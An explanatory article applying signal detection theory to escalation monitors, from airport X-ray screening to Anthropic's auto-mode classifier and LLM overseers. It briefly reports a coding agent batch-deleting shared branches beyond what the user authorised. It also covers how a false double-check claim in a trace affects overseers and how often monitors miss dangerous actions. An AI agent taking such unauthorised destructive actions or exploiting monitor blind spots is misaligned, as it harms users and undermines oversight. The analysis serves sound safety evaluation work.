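# Measuring escalation decisions by humans and AI: sensitivity, response bias and missed cases when true labels are rare

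## Escalations, misses and unnecessary alarms

An escalation system decides which cases can proceed and which a person, or a more senior person, must review first. Airports use such systems for luggage, hospitals for scans and, more recently, software companies for the actions of AI agents. The system can make a mistake by letting through a case that needed review or by escalating one that didn't. Usually nobody knows the truth about every case, so these mistakes can't simply be counted. The cases that need review are also a tiny fraction of the total, which makes some natural-looking measures badly misleading.

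A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes an incident with the company's own agent, Claude Code. A user asked it to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a body of code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides in the user's place whether to let such a command run or block it. A blocked command goes back to the agent, which tries another route, and the user has to step in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A block is an escalation in a slightly loose sense, because the command does not go ahead unexamined.

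In the other, older case, an airport security officer looks at the X-ray image of a bag and decides within seconds whether the bag is harmless or needs a secondary search. This search typically consists of a test for traces of explosives and a search by hand (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*).

Both situations have the same structure. An *event* is a case that truly needs escalation, and every other case is *harmless*. *Escalation* means passing a case to a human, or to a higher level of review, instead of letting it proceed. A case that the system does not escalate is a *silent case*. An escalated event is a *hit* and a silent event is a *miss*. An escalated harmless case is a *false alarm*, and a silent harmless case is a *correct rejection*. Ordinarily, nobody reviews the silent cases, which include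 both misses and correct rejections.

These four names come from signal detection theory. John Swets, one of the psychologists who developed it, borrowed the idea from radar experts of the Second World War, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*. Researchers at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group developed the mathematics in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote papers on ideal detectors, and Spike Tanner applied this work to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation (Acoustics Today, 2021). *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the underlying idea to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 treated a sensation as a noisy measurement, so that the lighter of two weights will sometimes feel heavier. The theory separates how well a detector can tell events from harmless cases (its sensitivity, d′) from how much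 evidence it needs before it escalates (its criterion).

### A hundred events in a hundred thousand cases

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 commands, of which 100 are events. The numbers are invented, and they assume we know the true labels of the cases that raised no alarm, which an operator normally would not.

| | Escalated | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
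| Harmless cases | 999 false alarms | 98,901 correct rejections | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are events, is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The *hit rate* is the share of events that the monitor escalates, 80 out of 100. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true-positive rate, and medical papers call it sensitivity, which can be confused with d′. The *miss rate* is the remaining 20%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that the monitor escalates, 999 out of 99,900, or 1%.

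Of the 1,079 escalations the reviewer has to work through, 80 are events and 999 are harmless. So 92.6% of the reviewer's work is unnecessary, with about 12.5 false alarms for every hit, even though the monitor's figures look decent. The false-alarm rate is only 1%, but harmless cases outnumber events by 999 to 1, so 1% of the harmless cases is far more than 80% of the events.

The phrase "unnecessary escalation rate" can therefore refer to two different quantities. The false-alarm rate divides the 999 unnecessary escalations by all harmless cases. The *unnecessary share* divides them by all escalations, and equals one minus what medical statisticians call the positive predictive value. A vendor could report this monitor's unnecessary escalation rate as 1% while the monitor's reviewers report it as 93%, and both figures would be correct.

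With *p* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the relation is

unnecessary share = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *hp*].

For the monitor above that gives 0.00999 / (0.00999 + 0.0008), or 0.926. The base rate appears in the formula alongside the two rates that describe the detector, so the unnecessary share can move while the detector stays exactly as it was. Here is the same monitor, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, on five different streams of 100,000 cases:

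| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | Unnecessary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 500 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 900 | 10.1% |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 55.3% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 999 | 92.6% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 1,000 | 99.2% |

The number of false alarms barely changes across the lower rows, because nearly all cases in each row are harmless, but the number of hits falls sharply. At a base rate of 0.1%, an operator who wanted only half of the escalations to be unnecessary would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.08% without losing any hits.

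The top row matters because tests often resemble it. Sterchi and colleagues gave professional screeners 128 X-ray images, half of which contained a prohibited item. The 122 screeners in the analysis had a mean hit rate of 70% and a mean false-alarm rate of 7%, so about 9% of the bags they picked out were harmless. If the same two rates held in a stream where one bag in a thousand contained a prohibited item, 99% of the bags picked out would be harmless. This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Sterchi and colleagues also cite experiments in which both rates fell as prohibited items became rarer.

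A reader who has only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate cannot work out what share of alarms are unnecessary, because that also depends on the base rate. Anthropic's account of auto mode gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, from 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and a miss rate of 17%, from 52 real dangerous actions, but no base rate. About a third of the blocks would be unnecessary if one action in 100 were dangerous, and 98% would be if one in 10,000 were.

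A detector's miss rate depends on the mix of events it faces, and harder events produce more misses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on tasks they had made deliberately ambiguous and found a miss rate of 81%. They attributed this to the different workload and did not think it contradicted Anthropic's 17%.

### Why accuracy is no help

Measuring overall accuracy does not avoid the choice between rates, because accuracy can be higher with no monitor at all. In the running example, the monitor is right about 80 events and 98,901 harmless cases, so its accuracy is 98.98%. If it were switched off, nothing would be escalated, all 99,900 harmless cases would count as correct, and accuracy would rise to 99.9%.

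The problem grows as events become rarer. The US Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, found 6,678 firearms at its checkpoints in 2024, or 7.4 per million passengers (TSA, 2025). That count leaves out any firearms that screeners missed, but if they missed none, an officer who let everyone through would have been right about more than 99.999% of passengers.

A test made up only of events has the opposite defect. Wixted describes a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and answers "yes" each time when asked whether the face is familiar. The score of 100% could come equally from a perfect memory or from saying yes to everything. Similarly, a monitor that blocks every command will get a perfect score on a test set containing only dangerous commands. The test has to include both events and non-events, and the results for each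 have to be kept separate.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI guardrails, which are filters placed in front of an agent's actions. Each operation appears in four contexts, two where it is permitted and two where it is forbidden, so a guardrail that always gives the same answer fails half of them. In the main test, the model Qwen3Guard allowed all 80 permitted requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, for a false-alarm rate of zero and a hit rate of 10%. It was included as a control; it screens for unsafe content and has no policy on authorisation. On a stream with a base rate of 0.1%, those two rates would give an accuracy of 99.91%, well above that of the monitor that catches eight events in ten.

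### What makes a case an event

The arithmetic so far assumes that every case is either an event or harmless, but we haven't yet said what makes it one or the other. Suppose the command that deletes branches from the shared server had run, and every deleted branch turned out to be a leftover that somebody had a copy of.

If an event is a case in which harm *occurred*, this was a harmless case, and letting it through was a correct rejection. If an event is a case that *risked* harm, letting it through was a miss, because the command was destructive and the copies existed only by luck. If an event is a breach of what the user *authorised*, the answer depends on what the user said. Under Anthropic's instructions to its classifier, "clean up my branches" does not count as permission for a batch delete, so by that standard it was also a miss. Had the user added "and delete the merged ones on the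 server too", the same command might have been harmless. An operator may also treat an *expert's verdict* as the truth, in which case the expert decides whether the command was an event.

In the running example, reclassifying this one command changes the count from 20 misses among 100 events to 19 among 99, which hardly matters. Changing the definition, however, affects whole classes of commands at once. The largest effect comes from counting only harm that occurred in a system where escalation stops the action. A blocked deletion destroys nothing, so all 80 hits become false alarms. At most 20 events remain, the hit rate falls to zero and the unnecessary share rises to 100%, although the monitor has not changed. Actual harm is a more sensible standard where escalation does not interrupt anything, for instance where a moderator reads a worrying conversation after it has ended.

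Risked harm avoids this problem but needs a scale and a cut-off. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had a model grade sessions from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a fully reversible action in the local workspace, 7 meant an action such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. A higher cut-off yields fewer events. The model also graded, on a separate scale, how explicitly the user had asked for the action, and the published comparison counts only harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for. It therefore excludes a catastrophic deletion that the user explicitly requested, which would count as an event on risked harm alone.

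Whether an action is authorised may not be visible in the action itself. In the test by Jing and colleagues, the operation and its arguments stay the same and only the evidence of permission varies. For example, a refund is allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden once someone has revoked it. A detector that is given only the command can get such cases right only by luck.

The firmness of expert verdicts seems to depend a good deal on the material and the judges. Jing and colleagues used three annotators with experience in security, who agreed unanimously on 186 of 200 contexts; discussion of the other 14 overturned three majority labels. Agreement was lower in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which had three volunteers judge whether 106 changes that agents proposed to make in simulated office tasks were authorised. They chose "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the 106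 changes had no clear majority for yes or no, so those 28 cannot be placed in a table with two rows.

### What counts as one case

The 100,000 cases also need a definition. For a coding agent, the natural unit is the action, but an action can be defined in different ways. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of joined commands as a single action, and a monitor that judged each command separately would have more cases and a different base rate. The miss rate also depends on whether the count includes actions that the detector never sees. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier. Ji and colleagues found a miss rate of 70.3% for the actions that the classifier evaluated, compared with 81% for all actions that changed something.

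Counting by session changes the figures much more. Suppose that each session consists of 50 actions and that the monitor's errors are independent of one another. A session of 50 harmless actions has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, even though the false-alarm rate per action is still 1%. The hit rate also rises, from 80% to 88% for sessions with one event, because in some sessions the monitor misses the event but escalates a harmless action. It is doubtful whether these sessions should count as hits. The base rate changes too, by an amount that depends on how the events cluster. If 100,000 actions make up 2,000 sessions, 100 events could fall in 100 sessions (a base rate of 5%) or in 20 (a base rate of 1%).

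Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4% is per action, so it can't be compared directly with the figure from Gusto, a customer that saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. If every block were a false alarm and errors were independent, a 0.4% rate would produce Gusto's figure in sessions of about 26 classified actions. But some of Gusto's blocks were presumably hits, and errors within a session probably cluster, so finding that its sessions were about that long would prove little.

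Airport screening rates can also be calculated per person or per item. The 6,678 firearms amount to 7.4 per million passengers. TSA's *2024 Year in Review* (2025) also reports more than 2 billion carry-on items, which puts the rate below 3.4 per million items. In the running example, a case is one action because the monitor passes or stops actions one at a time. The corresponding unit at the X-ray machine is the bag.

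## Sensitivity and response bias, and how to compute them

A monitor's hit rate and false-alarm rate both rise when it escalates more readily, so one pair of rates does not show at a glance whether the monitor distinguishes events from harmless cases well or just escalates readily. Wixted gives the example of two people who take a memory test in which half of the faces are old and half are new. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and the other says it to 98% and 50%. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, but according to signal detection theory their memories are equally good, and the second person just says "old" on weaker evidence.

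### Two bell curves and a cut-off

The theory assumes that a detector reduces each case to a single number, the strength of the evidence that the case is an event. For a software monitor this may be a suspicion score, and for an airport screener it is an impression that nobody else can observe. Events tend to get higher numbers than harmless cases, but the two groups overlap, because a routine deletion can look alarming and a destructive command can look routine. In the simplest version of the theory, the numbers for harmless cases form a bell curve (a normal distribution), and the numbers for events form another of the same width, further to the right. The detector escalates every case with a number above a fixed cut-off. The hit rate is the share of the event curve above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve above it.

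Distances on this scale are in standard deviations, the usual measure of a bell curve's width. The function z turns a share into a distance. z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV.

In the running example, the hit rate *h* is 80% and the false-alarm rate *f* is 1%. Put the mean of the harmless curve at 0. Only 1% of harmless cases lie above the cut-off, so the cut-off must be at 2.33, which is −z(0.01). Since 80% of events lie above the cut-off, the mean of the event curve must be 0.84 further to the right, which is z(0.80). The two means are therefore 3.17 standard deviations apart, and this distance is the sensitivity:

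d′ = z(*h*) − z(*f*) = 0.84 − (−2.33) = 3.17.

The criterion *c* is the distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the two means. The midpoint here is at 1.58, so the cut-off lies 0.74 above it:

*c* = −½[z(*h*) + z(*f*)] = −½[0.84 − 2.33] = 0.74.

A positive *c* means the detector is biased against escalating, and a negative *c* means it is biased towards escalating. When *c* = 0, the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate.

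An older measure of bias, β, is the height of the event curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the harmless curve there. For two normal curves of equal width, the algebra reduces to

ln β = *c*·d′.

For the monitor this gives 2.35, so β is about 10.5. An event is about 10.5 times as likely as a harmless case to produce evidence exactly at the escalation threshold. But harmless cases outnumber events by 999 to 1, so a command that only just triggers an escalation has about a 1% chance of being an event. β also depends on d′. With the same *c* of 0.74 and a d′ of 2, β would be 4.4.

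If the operator moves the cut-off and leaves the monitor alone, d′ stays at 3.17 and everything else changes:

| *c* | β | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 118 | 53% | 0.1% | 53 | 100 |
| 0.74 | 10.5 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 999 |
| 0 | 1 | 94% | 5.7% | 94 | 5,654 |
| −0.30 | 0.38 | 97% | 10% | 97 | 9,990 |

Raising the cut-off far enough would make only half of the escalations unnecessary, but it would leave about 44 hits and 44 false alarms, so more than half of the events would get through. Keeping all 80 hits at the false-alarm rate of 0.08% worked out earlier would take a d′ of 4.0, which no cut-off on the present monitor can produce. (Which cut-off is best for a given monitor depends on what each kind of error costs.)

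The same formulas apply to the real detectors in the previous section. The airport screeners' mean hit rate of 70% and mean false-alarm rate of 7% give a d′ of about 2.0 and a *c* of about 0.5. Anthropic's figures for auto mode, a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, give a d′ of about 3.6 and a *c* of about 0.85. Both values of *c* are positive, which means both detectors lean towards letting cases through. The classifier's higher d′ does not show that it is better at its job than the screeners are at theirs, because d′ also depends on how hard the cases are.

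### The ROC curve

Plotting a detector's hit rate on the vertical axis against its false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, for every cut-off, gives its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The four rows of the table above are points on one such curve. When d′ is zero, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate at every cut-off, so the curve is a straight diagonal. A higher d′ bends the curve towards the top left corner. Changing the criterion moves a detector to another point on the same curve, because its sensitivity stays the same.

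Nobody has to run the detector again for each cut-off. A single run is enough if the detector gives a graded rating instead of a yes or no. Suppose the monitor rates every command from 1 (surely harmless) to 5 (surely an event), and the boundaries between ratings happen to coincide with the four cut-offs in the table:

| Rating | Events | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53 | 100 |
| 4 | 27 | 899 |
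| 3 | 14 | 4,655 |
| 2 | 3 | 4,336 |
| 1 | 3 | 89,910 |

Counting only the 5s as escalations gives a hit rate of 53% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Adding the 4s gives 80% and 1%, adding the 3s gives 94% and 5.7%, and adding the 2s gives 97% and 10%. Psychologists get ROC curves in the same way, by asking people how confident they are in each answer. If a monitor produces a numerical score, every distinct score can serve as a cut-off.

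The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures sensitivity without depending on any one cut-off. It runs from 0.5 for a detector that can't tell the two groups apart to 1 for one that separates them perfectly. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen event gets a higher number than a randomly chosen harmless case. For two normal curves of equal width, z(AUC) = d′/√2. The monitor in the running example therefore has an AUC of 0.987, but 92.6% of its escalations are still unnecessary.

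### When the two curves differ in width

So far we have assumed that the detector's two bell curves have the same width. But events may well vary more than harmless cases do. Some destructive commands are blatant and others look like housekeeping, while most harmless commands resemble one another.

A plot of z(*h*) against z(*f*), called the z-ROC, can reveal such a difference. Let the harmless curve have mean 0 and width 1, let the event curve have mean μ, and let *s* be the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the event curve. Then for every cut-off

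z(*h*) = *s*·μ + *s*·z(*f*).

This is a straight line with slope *s*. If the widths are equal, the slope is 1 and z(*h*) − z(*f*) has the same value at every point, so a single pair of rates is enough to find d′. If events vary more, the slope is below 1, and z(*h*) − z(*f*) changes as the cut-off moves.

A second monitor might also have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and so the same d′ of 3.17, but a z-ROC slope of 0.6. If the operator raises the cut-off until the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the hit rate falls to 65% and the calculated d′ rises to 3.5. If the operator lowers it until the false-alarm rate is 10%, the hit rate rises to 93% and the calculated d′ falls to 2.75. The monitor's ability is the same at all three settings. At the loosest setting, the equal-width model would also predict 3 misses per 100 true cases, when there would be 7.

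The usual remedy is an index that takes the slope into account:

d_a = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) · [z(*h*) − *s*·z(*f*)].

For the second monitor it is 2.7 at every cut-off. Estimating the slope requires at least two operating points, so one published pair of rates is not enough to calculate d_a.

Wixted recommends the area under the curve for applied work because it requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions. When events are rare, however, the monitor with the larger area may catch fewer of them at low false-alarm rates. The second monitor's area is 0.972, lower than the first monitor's 0.987, yet at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it catches 65 events and the first catches 53. Most of the area comes from false-alarm rates above 10%, where a reviewer would have more than 10,000 cases to read. An operator who can tolerate only a low false-alarm rate should compare monitors in that range.

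Language models can have slopes well below 1. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer 8,000 factual questions at each of seven settings (168,000 trials in total). Correct answers counted as events and incorrect ones as harmless cases. The evidence was the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) of its own answer. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and setting, and as low as 0.52. In human recognition memory it is typically about 0.80. Cacioli suggests that the models encode some facts strongly and others weakly, so their correct answers vary more in probability than their errors.

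The direction of the result is less certain than 42 out of 42 suggests. Cacioli also fitted the two curves directly to get a second estimate of the ratio *s*. For the one model without instruction training, the z-ROC slope on the main question set was 0.78 and the fitted ratio was 1.17, so the two methods give opposite results for which curve is wider. They would agree if the curves were normal. The d_a results have a related problem. Mistral, one of the two instruction-trained models, has a d_a of 1.97, and the other, a Llama model, has 1.39, so Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better. But the areas under their curves, 0.713 and 0.773, put them in the opposite order, and Cacioli describes the area as the more robust measure and Mistral's d_a as sensitive to how the scores are grouped. The paper's formula for d_a also multiplies z(*h*), instead of z(*f*), by *s*, so the value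 would not stay constant along the line.

### Rates of 0 and 1

The formulas break down when a detector catches every event or raises no false alarms, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This happens all the time in small tests. Wixted replaces a rate of 1 with (*N* − 0.5)/*N* and a rate of 0 with 0.5/*N*, where *N* is the number of cases of that kind. A common alternative, the log-linear correction, applies to every rate and not just the extreme ones. It adds half a case to the count and one case to the total:

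*h* = (hits + 0.5)/(events + 1), *f* = (false alarms + 0.5)/(harmless cases + 1).

Either correction yields a finite d′, but its value depends heavily on the size of the test. Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches every event in the test. The log-linear correction gives a d′ of 4.4 if the test contains 25 events, 4.9 if it contains 100 and 5.6 if it contains 1,000.

In the test by Jing and colleagues, the guardrail Qwen3Guard blocked 8 of 80 forbidden requests and none of 80 permitted ones. Its corrected d′ is 1.25 and its *c* is 1.9. It is clearly reluctant to block, but its sensitivity is very uncertain, because a guardrail with a true false-alarm rate of 3.7% would still have a 5% chance of blocking none of 80 permitted requests, and at that rate d′ would be only 0.5.

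### A shift in bias, measured at the ceiling

The same difficulty affects a much larger experiment on AI systems that check other AI systems. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests what changes when the checker, or overseer, also sees an account of how the work was done. One worry is that a confident account could lead the overseer to approve bad work. Five language models acted as overseers on 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as price and service. Half of the recommendations were correct, and the other half broke exactly one requirement. The overseer saw customer reviews, one of which always revealed the violation if there was one, and had to accept or reject the recommendation. Rejection is the escalation here, and a flawed recommendation is the event.

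The reviews and the recommendation stayed the same while the account, which Chen and colleagues call a procedural trace, varied. There was either no trace, a concise summary in four steps, a detailed walk through each requirement, or a detailed walk with an added claim to have double-checked the requirement that the flawed recommendation broke. In half of the trials each review also carried a label naming the restaurant it was about. With three runs of every combination, the analysis covered 4,551 judgments. These are the pooled results for the trials without labels, with the number of misses worked out from the published rates:

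| Trace | Misses (of about 285) | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 39% | 0.80 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 3 | 50% | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 0 | 60% | 0.70 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with false claim | 0 | 60% | 0.70 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that detailed traces made the overseers more suspicious but no less able to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, and that "the entire accuracy drop is the criterion sliding". The rise in false alarms is solid, since it rests on hundreds of judgments and changed little when any one of the 19 tasks was left out. It varied widely between models. Qwen3-next went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, while the two Claude Opus models went from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. In 98% of their hits, the overseers named the requirement that the restaurant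 actually broke, so they were not catching errors simply by rejecting everything.

The claim about sensitivity is less well supported, because the hit rate was at its ceiling throughout. Applying the log-linear correction to the counts in the table reproduces the published values, which depend heavily on a handful of misses. In the last row, a single miss in 285 would have lowered d′ from 2.68 to 2.3, which is below the value with no trace. A true miss rate of 1% would make it about 2.1, and zero misses in 285 judgments can't rule that out, particularly when the judgments are repeated runs on 19 tasks. So d′ may have risen, stayed level or fallen somewhat. The disappearance of four misses also accounts for about 0.38 of the 0.64 shift in *c*, while the extra false alarms account for only 0.26.

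A better way to settle the matter within the same experiment would have been to plot an ROC curve for each kind of trace, using the confidence ratings that overseers gave on a scale of 0 to 100. For some overseers, the curve would have had few useful points. Qwen3-next, for example, reported a mean confidence of 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Including harder errors would also have helped. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, because the damning review was always on screen, the experiment can't show whether a polished trace would hide an error that takes some work to find.

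### Changes that should move only the bias

Distinguishing sensitivity from bias is useful only if the two can change independently. In experiments with people, researchers typically try to shift the criterion by changing the rewards for each answer or the proportion of events, and expect d′ to stay the same. The evidence so far suggests that language models roughly follow this pattern for some changes.

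Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight language models, each in a base and an assistant-trained version, whether German texts came from a human or an AI, with AI texts treated as events. He varied two things unrelated to the text itself: the order in which the prompt named the two answers, and a sentence stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. He computed d′ from the area under the ROC curve, using the model's relative preference for the two answers as the evidence, so the result did not depend on the cut-off.

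Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved *c* in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI", and the average change over all 72 was 1.19. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts, so *c* could not shift. The average change in d′ was much smaller, 0.14, with no consistent direction. Still, the 95% interval for the change in d′ excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about four. Among the 14 comparisons in which neither prompt led to near-uniform answers, *c* shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three. Swapping the order of the answers also changed *c* more than d′, by an average of 0.78 compared with 0.16.

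These results support the theory as an approximation, but they also show that a measured criterion can depend heavily on the prompt. The base version of OLMo 2 called 89% of short chat messages AI-written with the answers in one order and 0% with the answers in the other. In such a case, a criterion measured with one prompt is a poor guide to the criterion with another. The models also adjusted by the wrong amount to the stated share of AI-written texts. When that share goes from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer's odds of "AI" are multiplied by 16 for every text, a shift of 2.77 in log-odds. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six assistant versions overshot, by up to a factor of four.

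Laubrock also found values of d′ below zero. Response bias cannot produce these, so moving the cut-off would not fix them. The assistant version of Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, meaning that it tended to treat the human articles as more AI-like than the AI ones. But simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the same articles with a median d′ of 2.66, so the models contained information that their answers did not reflect. A low d′ therefore describes only the output measured, and reading the same model in a different way may give a higher one.

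Temperature, the setting that governs how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each word, did not change bias alone in the question-answering study described above. Mathematically, raising it resembles a change in how evidence turns into a response, and Cacioli had predicted in advance that it would shift *c* and leave the area under the curve unchanged. The criterion did shift, from about −2.9 to −1.4 at the extremes, but the area also grew by 0.07 to 0.15. For the Llama model without instruction training, the area rose from 0.751 to 0.857, while the share of correct answers dropped from 59% to 34%.

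At a higher temperature the model gives different answers, so the set of correct and incorrect answers changes along with their scores, even though the model has not become more knowledgeable. In a human perception experiment, the observer sees the same stimulus whatever the rewards are. The size of these effects is uncertain because a human check found that the automatic scoring missed 30% of correct answers, so many of them were counted as errors. Telling the models to be cautious did not change response bias alone either. A conservative instruction moved *c* by at most 0.11 and reduced d_a by 0.11 to 0.25. The models were small and their task was not escalation, but an operator who adjusts a monitor's threshold through its temperature or instructions should measure d′ again afterwards.

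### What a change in *c* leaves open

*c* can change while d′ stays the same even if the detector has not changed its rule for escalating. Suppose an update to the running example's monitor raises the score of every command, dangerous or harmless, by 0.74, and the cut-off stays where it was. The distance between the curves is still 3.17, but the cut-off now lies at their midpoint, so *c* has fallen from 0.74 to 0. The false-alarm rate is now 5.7% and the hit rate 94%, and lowering the cut-off by 0.74 would have produced the same rates. *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, by Witt, Taylor and colleagues, makes this point about perception. A change in bias without a change in d′ does not show that people saw the same thing and only answered differently, though researchers often take it as proof.

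In the restaurant experiment too, a detailed trace may have made the overseers reject on weaker evidence, or it may have made every recommendation look worse. Some of Chen and colleagues' results favor the second explanation. In about 60% of the false alarms without labels, the overseer complained that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Once the reviews had labels, that complaint disappeared and the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation fell by about two thirds. A label gives the overseer new information, and fewer false alarms with a hit rate still near 100% are what higher sensitivity would produce, although Chen and colleagues treat the change as the criterion moving back. Even with labels, false alarms continued to rise with the level of detail in three of the five overseers, so a change of criterion may still explain part of the effect.

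The psychologist J. D. Balakrishnan raised a more radical objection in the late 1990s. If a detector has a shifted cut-off, its ratings should show it. In the table of ratings above, the monitor escalates the 4s and 5s but not the 3s, even though a 3 is evidence of an event: 14% of events get a 3, compared with under 5% of harmless cases. Balakrishnan looked for this pattern in experiments with people in which β had changed as the theory predicts, and did not find it. People switched answers at the point where the evidence switched from favouring one answer to favouring the other. He concluded that β does not show a shifted decision rule, and that the change was in the evidence itself.

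Mueller and Weidemann replied in *Decision noise* (2008) that people cannot keep a cut-off perfectly constant. If the boundaries between ratings vary from trial to trial, some 3s become 4s and some 4s become 3s, which can hide a real shift. Balakrishnan answered with evidence from response times, which he thought this explanation could not account for, and Mueller and Weidemann responded that noise in response times can produce the same pattern. Their reply allows for a movable criterion in people but does not prove that there is one.

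When a monitor compares a numerical score with a stored threshold, the operator can find out why *c* changed by looking up the threshold and plotting the scores. If the threshold stayed the same, the scores moved. Human reviewers and language models that return only a verdict provide no threshold or scores to check, so *c* describes their pattern of errors without identifying its cause.

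## Where the threshold for escalation should sit

The best cut-off for a monitor depends on how common events are and on how much each kind of error costs. Let C_miss be the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm, each measured as the extra cost compared with the right decision on the same case. With *p*, *h* and *f* as before (base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate), the average cost per case is

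*p*(1 − *h*) · C_miss + (1 − *p*)*f* · C_FA.

Lowering the cut-off shrinks the first term and increases the second. To find the balance, take all the cases with one particular strength of evidence, and suppose that an event is β times as likely as a harmless case to produce it. Events and harmless cases then occur among them in the ratio *p*β to 1 − *p*. Escalating them saves *p*β · C_miss in misses and adds (1 − *p*) · C_FA in false alarms. The cut-off belongs where these two amounts are equal:

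β* = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [C_FA/C_miss].

For two bell curves of equal width, the matching criterion is *c** = ln β*/d′.

The same rule is easier to use as a probability. At the cut-off, the odds that a case is an event equal C_FA/C_miss, so the operator should escalate when the probability of an event exceeds

C_FA/(C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for escalation is 10%. This version of the threshold doesn't include the base rate because a correct probability already reflects it.

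In the running example, β is 10.5 and harmless cases outnumber events by 999 to 1. Dividing 999 by 10.5 gives 95, so the monitor's threshold is about right if a miss does about 95 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, this threshold suits events that do damage equivalent to about three hours of work. Three hours may be a fair estimate for a deleted branch, but it is far too low for a deleted customer database.

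Here is where the cut-off should sit for the same monitor, with a d′ of 3.17, at other cost ratios:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Escalate above a probability of | *c** | Hits | False alarms (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.18 | 28 | 8 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.45 | 55 | 120 |
| 95 | 1.04% | 0.74 | 80 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 94 | 5,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | −0.73 | 99 | 19,600 |

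The top row is the threshold that maximises accuracy, since accuracy counts both errors equally. It lets 72 of the 100 events through.

An operator needs only a rough idea of the cost ratio. If a miss really costs 50 or 200 false alarms, keeping the present threshold makes the total cost 6% to 8% higher than it could be. An error of a factor of ten is more serious. At a true ratio of 1,000, the present threshold costs almost twice as much as the best one. At a true ratio of 10, the operator would do better to switch the monitor off than to leave it at its present setting, because it raises 12.5 false alarms for every hit. (Raising the cut-off would be better still.)

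A threshold that is right on a test set can be badly wrong in use. Suppose an operator accepts the ratio of 95 and tunes the monitor on a test in which half of the commands are events. The formula then gives a β* of 1/95 and a criterion of −1.44. On the real stream, where one command in 1,000 is an event, the monitor would escalate 44% of harmless commands at that setting.

### The price of an extra hit

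Raising the running monitor's hit rate from 80% to 90% without improving its sensitivity raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 3%. The reviewer sees 10 more events and 1,960 more false alarms, or roughly 200 extra reviews for each additional event. Raising the hit rate from 90% to 95% takes about 680 extra reviews per additional event, and raising it from 95% to 99% takes about 3,400.

These figures are averages over each step, and the number of false alarms added per extra hit also rises within each step. The next hit below the present cut-off adds 95 false alarms, while the last one before the hit rate reaches 90% adds about 380. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 250 false alarms would gain by moving from a hit rate of 80% to 90%, but would gain more by stopping somewhere in between.

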